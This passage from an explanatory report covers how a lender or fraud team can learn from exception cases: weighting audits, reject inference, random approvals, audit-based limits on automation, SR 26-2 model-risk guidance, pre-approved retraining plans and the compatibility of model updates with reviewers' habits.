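The lender can use the same weights in training, so that the model doesn't treat routed cases as typical, but this reduces the effective sample size. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) uses a standard formula for that size, the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 1,000 cases of weight 1 and 180 of weight 50, the result is 10,000² / 451,000, or about 222. By this measure, the lender's 1,180 reviewed cases contain about as much information on the whole population as 222 cases drawn at random.

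### When the selection probability is zero

Suppose the lender decides that applications scoring below 2% are too safe to audit, and no exception rule selects any of the 3,000 in this group. Their selection probability is then zero, so we can't divide by it. In practice, the sum leaves these applications out because none of them reaches a reviewer.

If the other 6,000 applications contain an estimated 200 errors, that makes about 350 errors among 7,000 applications. The remaining 3,000 could contain anywhere from none to 3,000 errors, so the overall error rate could be anything from 3.5% to 33.5%. Giving more weight to applicants who score 2.1% helps only if they resemble those below 2%, and the lender has no data to test whether they do. Auditing 1 in 200 of the safest applications would be much better than auditing none.

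Historical lending data contain gaps of this kind on a much larger scale. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examined 390,644 applications to LendingClub from 2012. The company issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 (16.2%) defaulted. It issued no loans to the 180,903 applicants with credit scores below 660, 46% of the total. Without further assumptions, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2% to 89% if every applicant had received a loan.

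*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that, with selective labels, the usual assumption that every case has a non-zero probability of being selected is rarely reasonable. The outcomes of the cases that people find easiest to reject are never observed, so a mistake that reviewers share could last longest in those cases.

### Guessing how declined applicants would have repaid

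An audit of a declined application can reveal a mistyped income but not whether the applicant would have repaid. Reject inference methods use approved loans and the declined applicants' recorded inputs to estimate these missing outcomes.

Most of the methods depend on why the outcomes are missing. Outcomes are *missing at random* if, among applicants with the same recorded inputs, approval is unrelated to whether they would repay. This is plausible when software makes every decision from those inputs. Outcomes are *missing not at random* if approval also depended on something unrecorded that predicts repayment, such as the tiler's letter. Reviewers who use such information therefore make the lender's data harder to correct, unless the lender records what they saw.

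*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) compares the methods using unusually good data. Monedo, an online lender, had approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random, including loans it would normally have refused. Of the randomly approved loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of those approved normally. The researchers used each method to train models on the normally approved loans, then tested the models on the randomly approved ones.

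| Method | Main assumption about declined applicants | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | A model fitted to approved applicants also works for them | 0.798 |
| Label them all bad | None would have repaid | 0.668 |
| Hard cut-off | The current model's score separates good from bad | 0.803 |
| Parcelling | The lender can set a realistic default rate for each score band | 0.804 |
| Reweighting | Recorded inputs explain who was approved | 0.804 |
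| Two-step Heckman model | A second model describes the approval process correctly | 0.803 |
| Bias-aware self-learning | Confident guesses about a chosen few are mostly right | 0.817 |

The last method, which the researchers developed themselves, discards declined applicants who are very unlike or very like approved ones. It labels only the remaining applicants for whom a simple model makes confident predictions, then trains a stronger model. It performed best, but only modestly better than ignoring declined applicants. Three of the researchers had worked at Monedo.

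The larger gain came from *testing* models differently. When the researchers tested a model only on approved loans, their estimates of its AUROC for all applicants were typically off by 0.123. They reduced this error to 0.011 by adding declined applicants to the test data, giving them random outcomes based on their old scores, and averaging over many draws. Under their assumptions about loan size and losses, better testing was worth about $29 a loan and better training about $3, so a lender with limited time should probably fix its tests first.

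Specialists still disagree about how much reject inference helps. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), some attribute any benefit to chance, while others expect moderate improvements. In *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025) criticise the common practice of extrapolating from accepted to rejected applicants as if the two groups behaved alike.

Another approach looks for a "shadow variable", an input that predicts repayment but had no influence on approval once the other inputs and repayment itself are taken into account. According to Bücker, lenders seldom have one because they use every input that helps predict default when deciding whom to approve. He reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and a much larger second dataset, and found no usable shadow variable in either.

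### Approving some applicants at random

The lender can replace these assumptions with evidence by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally decline. In Scarone and Baeza-Yates's experiments, approving 2% to 5% of these applicants was enough to show how serious the feedback was, at almost no cost.

The invented lender would lose more money. A default costs it $4,600 and a repaid loan earns it $400. Suppose half of the 1,800 applicants above 10% have a 12% chance of default and the other half have a 28% chance. The lender would lose an average of $200 per loan to the first half and $1,000 per loan to the second.

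| Plan | Loans a month | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of everyone | 36 | $21,600 |
| 4% of the safer half, none of the others | 36 | $7,200 |
| 3% of the safer half, 1% of the others | 36 | $14,400 |

*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) limits the cost by capping how far below the normal standard a lender goes and how often, much like the second plan. The second plan is the cheapest, but it gives 900 applicants a selection probability of zero, so the lender will never learn about them. The third plan keeps every probability above zero, with weights of about 33 and 100. The lender could also offer smaller loans, but people may repay $1,000 more reliably than $6,000.

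Random approvals can harm borrowers as well as the lender. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) uses a model of lending in which repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score, defaulting lowers it, and being declined leaves it unchanged. If repayment adds 20 points and default removes 100, borrowers with a 12% chance of default gain 5.6 points on average, and those with a 28% chance lose 13.6. Randomly approving borrowers in the riskier half to collect data for the lender is therefore likely to do some of them lasting harm.

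On the other hand, an applicant whom the model misjudged gets a loan she could not otherwise have had, and later applicants like her benefit from the correction. Declining everyone indefinitely also harms people, though nobody can identify them. A defensible scheme would exclude anyone who clearly can't afford the repayments, offer lenient terms to borrowers who fall behind, and stop once the lender has learned what it needs to know. EU consumer credit law generally allows a loan only if the lender's assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the obligations, so a lender there would need legal advice before approving anyone at random.

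### When audits can justify automation

Payment fraud is easier to study than default because outcomes are known within weeks and an analyst can often confirm whether a payment was fraudulent. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) asks how much audit evidence a firm needs before it lets software approve or block payments on its own.

He starts by showing that no amount of past data can guarantee that today's error rate is below any limit short of 100%. The firm has audited past payments, but it doesn't yet know which of today's payments are fraudulent. There could be two versions of today with identical available data, one in which none of the payments the software approves is fraudulent and another in which all of them are, because a new gang has learned to imitate ordinary customers. No calculation can tell the two apart, so the firm has to assume something about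 how quickly risk can change.

Deng's assumption is that today's error rate is no higher than the average risk in the audited period plus an allowance, *L*, for each day or hour of the evidence's average age. The software may act alone on a range of scores only if

*U* + *L* × average age ≤ limit,

where *U* is a cautious upper estimate of the audited error rate. The firm must choose *L* before it looks at the audit errors. All other payments go to analysts.

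In one example, 6,643 audits, on average 15.2 days old, found 85 errors. *U* was 1.906%, below the 2% limit, so with *L* at zero the software could approve that range of scores. If the firm had assumed that risk might rise by 0.01 percentage points a day, adding an allowance of 0.15 points would have brought the total to 2.06%, and the range would have failed.

Deng tested the method on online purchases (IEEE-CIS), two days of European card payments (ULB-Worldline) and Bitcoin transactions (Elliptic++).

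| | IEEE-CIS | ULB-Worldline | Elliptic++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit rate | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Limit on fraud among approved cases | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Automated | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| Reviewed by people | 24.1% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Fraud among approved cases | 1.38% | 0.013% | 1.93% |

The shares of automated and reviewed cases add up to more than 100% because people also audit some of the automated cases. More auditing can reduce or increase people's work. On the IEEE-CIS data, people had to review 27.0% of payments at a 5% audit rate, 23.2% at 10% and 37.6% at 30%. With too few audits, the software qualified to act alone on fewer payments, and with too many, the audits themselves took up the analysts' time.

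The automation rates in the table assume that *L* is zero, meaning that risk doesn't rise while the evidence ages. When Deng let risk rise by 2.5% of the limit in each period (a day, an hour or a time step, depending on the dataset), automation fell to 5.4%, 5.4% and 59.5%. At 10%, automation fell to zero in all three datasets. The past data were too sparse to show which value of *L* was realistic, so the most important number in the method still has to be chosen by judgement.

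He also simulated both the audits and the delays before outcomes became known, because the public datasets contain no real audits or analysts' decisions. Each simulated audit revealed the dataset's label, whereas a tired analyst might have got it wrong. The study shows that the calculation works under its assumptions, but not that a fraud department would save money or make fewer mistakes.

The age of the evidence is a bigger obstacle for a lender. If default takes two years to establish and risk could rise by 0.1 percentage points a month, the allowance for that rise alone would be at least 2.4 points. Checks for wrong incomes don't have this delay, but 180 audits could support a 2% limit with 95% confidence only if they found no errors, and the lender's audits found four.

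### Four ways to use a disposition

| Use | Suitable when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Label | A person can settle the question from the file | The model copies reviewers' mistakes |
| Weight | Several people have judged the same case independently | The lender discards the hard cases |
| New feature | The underlying fact is available before scoring | The model relies on information it won't have |
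| Error report | Someone can check what went wrong | It takes staff time |

Reviewers' decisions can serve as labels for questions such as whether a payslip is genuine, preferably when the reviewer answered before seeing the software's recommendation. They shouldn't be used as labels for whether a borrower will default, because a model trained to predict whether a reviewer would decline an application can't reveal that reviewers decline too many seasonal workers.

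A lender can weight each training label by how much reviewers agree on it. If three people judge a payslip independently and two call it fake, that label can count for less than a unanimous one. But people disagree most about difficult payslips, so a model trained mainly on the easy ones may be no better at the difficult ones, where the lender needs help.

The model scores each application before a reviewer sees it, so a reason code such as "seasonal earnings" would be blank for every new applicant if it were used as an input. The code captures something the reviewer knew that was missing from the model's inputs, so the lender should collect that fact directly, for example by asking for annual earnings on the application form, and then wait for outcomes that show whether it predicts repayment.

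A lender that uses dispositions as error reports needs them only to locate possible errors. If 40 notes in one month mention annual incomes in the monthly field, a member of staff can check the 40 files without assuming that the reviewers were right. This is probably the best default for a lender with three reviewers and a two-year wait for outcomes. It is also the only one of the four uses in which a second person would have to miss a reviewer's mistake for it to enter the model.

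## How should findings from exceptions change the model and the rules?

Suppose that in May, reviewers note 24 freelancers who entered a quarterly income in the monthly field, as the translator did. In earlier months they noted about five. If the lender retrained its model because these borrowers will probably default more often than it predicts, the new model would treat every freelancer with a stated income of $9,000 a month as riskier, including those who really earn it. Other freelancers would also keep making the mistake.

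### Choosing a remedy

A group of exceptions with something in common, such as a reason code or a branch, can call for any of seven responses.

| Response | Finding that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Correct the data | The model received a wrong value |
| Clarify the policy | Trained reviewers apply the same rule differently to the same evidence |
| Change a threshold | The rule works as written, but many of the cases it selects aren't worth a review |
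| Train reviewers | Most reviewers handle these cases well, but one or two don't |
| Retrain the model | The inputs are right, but the group's default rate differs from the prediction |
| Restrict the model's use | The model does badly on a group, and there are too few outcomes to retrain it |
| Do nothing | The group could easily have arisen by chance, or a fix would cost more than the errors |

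The lender should check the data first, because data errors can be mistaken for any of the other problems. If recorded incomes are wrong, predictions will seem poor, reviewers will disagree and thresholds will seem misplaced.

The model and the rules should often stay as they are after a finding. If an analyst tests 100 combinations of branch and reason code each month at the 5% significance level, about five will look unusual by chance. The analyst should record the decision to wait, then check the same combinations in the next month's data.

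### Finding unclear rules

Exceptions can also show that a policy is unclear. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how the online retailer Wayfair decides whether a photograph meets the 11 business rules for a product's main image. The researchers ran a language model in two modes, one that answered directly and one that could reason first, and trained a router to choose between them or send the image to a person. They then compared both modes with human decisions on each rule, using 1,405 test images.

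| Rule | Direct mode correct | Reasoning mode correct | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product is the main focus | 68.1% | 79.4% | 17.4% |
| At least 75% of the front is visible | 76.7% | 78.5% | 16.7% |
| Image looks like a clean photograph | 80.6% | 81.9% | 14.5% |
| Standard view of the product | 79.3% | 80.1% | 14.0% |
| Correct number of pieces | 90.1% | 84.3% | 6.3% |
| Six objective rules, such as no people | 95.2–99.0% | 91.0–99.3% | 0% |

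All the joint errors were on the five rules that require judgement. One of those rules has a numerical limit, but the limit doesn't make the rule clear because it is hard to tell how much of a table's front is visible in a photograph taken from an angle.

Lyu and colleagues didn't test whether rewriting the rules would reduce errors. They also counted every human decision as correct, and the router's reported accuracy of 82.8% depends on that assumption. The router sent 21.7% of images to people, and the model was right on only about 78% of the rest.

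To find out whether an unclear rule or the software is causing exceptions, a lender can have two reviewers judge the same files independently. Suppose they agree on only 18 of 30 files about whether late payments had a "temporary cause". The lender rewrites the phrase as "a documented event that has ended, with no late payment in the past three months". If the reviewers then agree on 27 of 30 new files, the old wording was probably the problem. If the reviewers had agreed with each other from the start and only the software had reached different answers, the lender should examine the software.

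### From first signal to approved change

The head of loan review gives the 24 freelancers' files to a second reviewer, who checks them against bank statements and confirms the error in 21. An analyst finds that 18 of the 21 came through a new form for freelancers, launched on 1 May, which asks for "income in the latest period". Only 2,000 of the month's 10,000 applicants used it.

The flip test reruns an application with likely corrections. The corrections include dividing income by 12 but not by 3, so the 21 files reached reviewers for other reasons, and more errors may have gone unnoticed. Staff check a random 200 of the 1,800 new-form applications that no rule selected and find six with quarterly incomes. That suggests about 54 among the 1,800, though the number could be from 25 to 115. In two of the six, repayments exceed 40% of the applicant's real income, so the error also let those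 two applicants past the repayment cap.

The head of credit risk decides against retraining because she has no evidence that the model misjudges freelancers who enter their incomes correctly. Reviewer training would help with files like the translator's, but most of these applications never reach a reviewer. She chooses to change the form to ask for an amount and a period, from which the software calculates monthly income. Until the new form is ready, the flip test will also divide income by 3.

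| Step | Owner | Closing test |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the error | Head of loan review | A second reader finds it in the bank statements |
| Find the cause | Data analyst | In a fresh week of applications, the error is again much more common on the new form |
| Limit the harm | Head of loan operations | Every unpaid loan from the new form has a verified income, and staff have contacted borrowers over the cap |
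| Choose the remedy | Head of credit risk | Someone who didn't design the form has challenged the choice, and the log gives the reasons |
| Test the change | Form's product manager | Trial applicants paid monthly, quarterly and yearly all get the right monthly figure |
| Approve the release | Chief risk officer | All tests have passed, and staff have practised returning to the old version |
| Close the case | Internal auditor | A random 300 applications on the revised form contain no quarterly incomes |

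Finding no errors in a sample of 300 would show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. If the auditor finds an error, the case stays open.

A legal article on Mondaq distinguishes a stated control from the mechanism that carries it out and from the evidence that it operated. The test for closing a finding should also measure the result. For example, if reviewers were trained to notice quarterly incomes, the test should check their decisions on later files, because an attendance list proves only that they went to the session.

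### Why a falling exception rate is ambiguous

Suppose the flip test selects 460 applications in June and 300 in July, after the revised form goes live. The total may have fallen because applicants are making fewer mistakes, or because the revised form stores income under a new field name. In the second case, the flip test would still read the old field, have no income figure to divide and select no applications because of income.

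| Check | Applicants make fewer mistakes | The rule has stopped matching |
|---|---|---|
| Send test applications with known errors through the system daily | The rule selects them all | The rule misses some |
| Count the applications in which the rule found every field it needs | Still about 10,000 | Far fewer |
| Have a separate program apply the rule's wording to the logged inputs | It produces the same list | It produces a longer list |
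| Audit random applications that no rule selected | No more errors than before | More errors than before |

The first three checks take a day or so, while the audit may need months to find enough errors.

The mix of applicants can also change. If the rule selects 10% of 2,000 freelancers and 1.25% of 8,000 other applicants, it selects 300 people. If freelancers fall to 1,000 and the others rise to 9,000, it selects about 210, although neither group's rate has changed. The lender should therefore compare rates within groups.

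A fall in score-band exceptions after retraining needs a different check. Suppose the new model lowers the average predicted default risk of 1,000 applicants from 7% to 4%, so the lender approves them without review. About 40 will default if the new model is more accurate, but about 70 will if it is only more confident. Final outcomes take two years, but the lender can check earlier by comparing the share of these borrowers who fall 30 days behind with the shares for earlier borrowers who scored 4% and 7%.

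### The US guidance, SR 26-2

SR 26-2 is the guidance on model risk that the US banking agencies issued in April 2026 to replace SR 11-7, which dated from 2011. It describes four practices that apply directly to the freelancers' case:

- *Ongoing monitoring* checks whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets change. A new application form is one such change.
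- *Outcomes analysis*, the comparison of outputs with real results, also helps to test expert judgement where a model's design relies heavily on it.
- *Effective challenge* is critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and standing in the organisation to get something changed. A junior analyst who finds a fault but can't delay a release doesn't meet this description.
- *Documentation* helps staff keep operations running and track recommendations, responses and exceptions.

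The guidance is not binding. The Federal Reserve states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, but they may still face action if they manage model risk badly enough to break the law or act unsafely. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to some smaller banks with many complex models. The invented lender is much smaller, but the four practices take little effort to adopt on a small scale.

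Generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) are outside its scope because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. The OCC said in April that the agencies would soon request information on banks' use of AI.

On 4 November the OCC published a separate framework to help its examiners assess such systems, which adds no requirements for banks. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, the OCC recognises that conventional validation may not be enough for systems that change frequently or whose outputs vary.

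### What the exclusion of rules means

SR 26-2 excludes deterministic rules only when they have no underlying statistical, economic or financial theory, so some of the lender's exception rules are easier to classify than others.

| Exception rule | Probable status under SR 26-2 |
|---|---|
| No account closure without a reviewer's disposition | Excluded, because it is a plain condition |
| Score band from 6% to 10% | Arguable, because the comparison is simple but the limits come from a calculation of expected costs |
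| Flip test | Arguable, because the list of corrections is a plain rule but the test reruns the model |
| Conformal detector for unfamiliar cases | Probably covered, because it uses a statistical method to estimate how unusual a case is |

Consultants expect banks to use the exclusion. KPMG's *From compliance to value* describes the narrower definition as allowing "aggressive inventory de-scoping", or removing many tools from the list that model-risk staff oversee. Stout, another consultancy, suggests that basic alert thresholds for detecting money laundering may no longer count as models. Shortening the list could free validators to work on riskier tools, but Charles River Associates (2026) cautions that excluding a tool from the definition doesn't eliminate its risk.

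In its November framework, the OCC (2026) similarly warns that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. Exception rules can also be simple but risky. If someone changed the lower limit of the score band from 6% to 9%, the system would automatically approve everyone between those scores, including applicants above the 8% cut-off. Validators could test the model without finding a fault, because the model itself would be working correctly. The lender should keep its exception rules in the same inventory as its models, each with an owner, a version number and release tests, whether or not the guidance treats them as models.

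### Approving retraining in advance

US makers of medical devices that use AI can get some future changes authorised in advance by describing them in what the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan. National Law Review dates the current guidance on these plans to 18 August 2025. In the earlier version, the FDA (2024) described the approach as often the least burdensome way for manufacturers to keep improving a device while maintaining reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective.

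A predetermined change control plan has three parts: the planned modifications; the method for developing, validating and implementing them; and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer needs no further authorisation for changes that the plan specifies and that follow its method.

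A lender could write a similar plan for its own retraining:

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Planned modifications | Re-estimate the weights of the existing inputs every quarter; add no inputs, and leave the thresholds and the definition of default unchanged |
| Method | Train on a new snapshot, replay the past three months, then run in parallel for four weeks |
| Impact assessment | Expected gain in calibration, main risks to applicants, and a limit of 2% on automatic actions that change |

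If a retrained model changes 3% of automatic actions, it falls outside the plan and needs full approval. Writing down the limit beforehand stops staff from relaxing it for a model they already like. But small permitted changes can accumulate. After eight quarterly changes of up to 2% each, as many as 16% of actions could differ from those of the first approved model, so the lender needs to compare each version with that model as well as with the previous one.

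The FDA's scheme also has an outside authority judge the plan. At the lender, the chief risk officer would approve it, and might accept generous limits if under pressure to increase lending.

### Tests before release

In a replay, the lender runs a new model and the current rules on past applications and compares the results with the old ones. Suppose that, for one month's 10,000 applications, the new model makes these changes:

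| Old action | New action | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Review | 120 |
| Review | Approve | 90 |
| Review | Decline | 60 |
| Decline | Review | 30 |

The number of reviews would stay the same because 150 applications would enter review and 150 would leave. But 300 people would be treated differently, so staff should read a sample of their files. A replay can't show whether the 30 people the old model declined would have repaid, or how reviewers will respond to the new scores.

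In parallel running, also called shadow deployment, the new model scores live applications while the old model still determines their outcomes. This can reveal faults that a replay misses, such as a field that arrives late or a change in the mix of applicants. For medical devices that use generative AI, the FDA is considering both replay on past patient data and shadow deployment, as well as randomised studies where the risk warrants them (Mondaq, *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The FDA's August paper requests comments and imposes no requirements (National Law Review, *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*).

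Subgroup checks can reveal errors that cancel out in the total. Suppose a new model predicts 500 defaults among 10,000 past borrowers, and 500 occurred. It predicts 24 defaults among the 400 seasonal workers, where 44 occurred, and 476 among the other borrowers, where 456 occurred. The gap for seasonal workers is about four standard deviations, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If there were only 20 seasonal workers, the lender would expect about one default and could learn almost nothing from the comparison.

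Rollback means returning to the previous version. The lender should keep the old model, exception rules, form and reviewer screen as a set, because an old model may not be able to read a new form's fields. The lender also needs a written trigger for rollback, such as a 10% rise in automatic declines within a week, and someone with authority to act on it the same day.

Restoring the old model doesn't undo the new one's decisions. Staff have to find the applicants the new model wrongly declined and reconsider them. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) advises banks to plan for outages and for systems that run but give wrong results. It also advises them to have tested procedures for fallback and for compensating or otherwise helping affected customers.

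### When a better model makes the team worse

A new model can pass all these tests and still lead to worse decisions, because reviewers have learned where the old model fails. Suppose the lender's old payslip software is wrong about 8 payslips in 100, all handwritten. The reviewer knows this, checks every handwritten payslip and corrects all 8. The new software reads handwriting perfectly but is wrong about 5 payslips in 100, all from a payroll app that the reviewer trusts, so she misses them. The software's accuracy rises from 92% to 95%, but the accuracy of the final decisions falls from 100% to 95%.

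Gagan Bansal and colleagues demonstrated this effect in 2019 in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. Participants in an online experiment decided whether to rely on an AI's judgement of simulated objects and gradually learned when it was wrong. When an update made the AI more accurate but introduced errors where people had learned to trust it, the teams did worse. The researchers measure an update's compatibility by

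compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right.

For the payslips, this is 87/92, or about 95%. On datasets for reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk, Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. They proposed an extra penalty during training for errors on cases the old model got right. A larger penalty makes the update more compatible but can reduce its overall accuracy.

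In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise the expected performance of a human-AI team. The most accurate model did not always give the best expected team performance. This result relied on a simple mathematical description of when a person accepts advice, so it needs testing with real reviewers.

The 2019 measure requires each prediction to be right or wrong, which doesn't suit a borrower's probability of default. In 2023 Erkin Ötleş and colleagues proposed a version for risk scores, based on pairs of patients, one who died and one who survived. It measures how often the new model correctly ranks the pairs that the old model ranked correctly. In tests on hospital records, they could make updated models more compatible with the old ones without making them worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients. A lender could do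 the same with pairs of borrowers, one who defaulted and one who repaid.

Exception rules can become outdated, just as reviewers' habits can. If the lender has a rule that sends every handwritten payslip to a person, the new software makes that rule unnecessary, while no rule sends payslips from the payroll app to a person. Before the release, the lender should use the replay to find the new errors, write a rule for any that share a feature, and add examples to the seeded files that test reviewers. With only three reviewers, showing them where the new software fails will probably cost less than training a less accurate version to suit their old habits.
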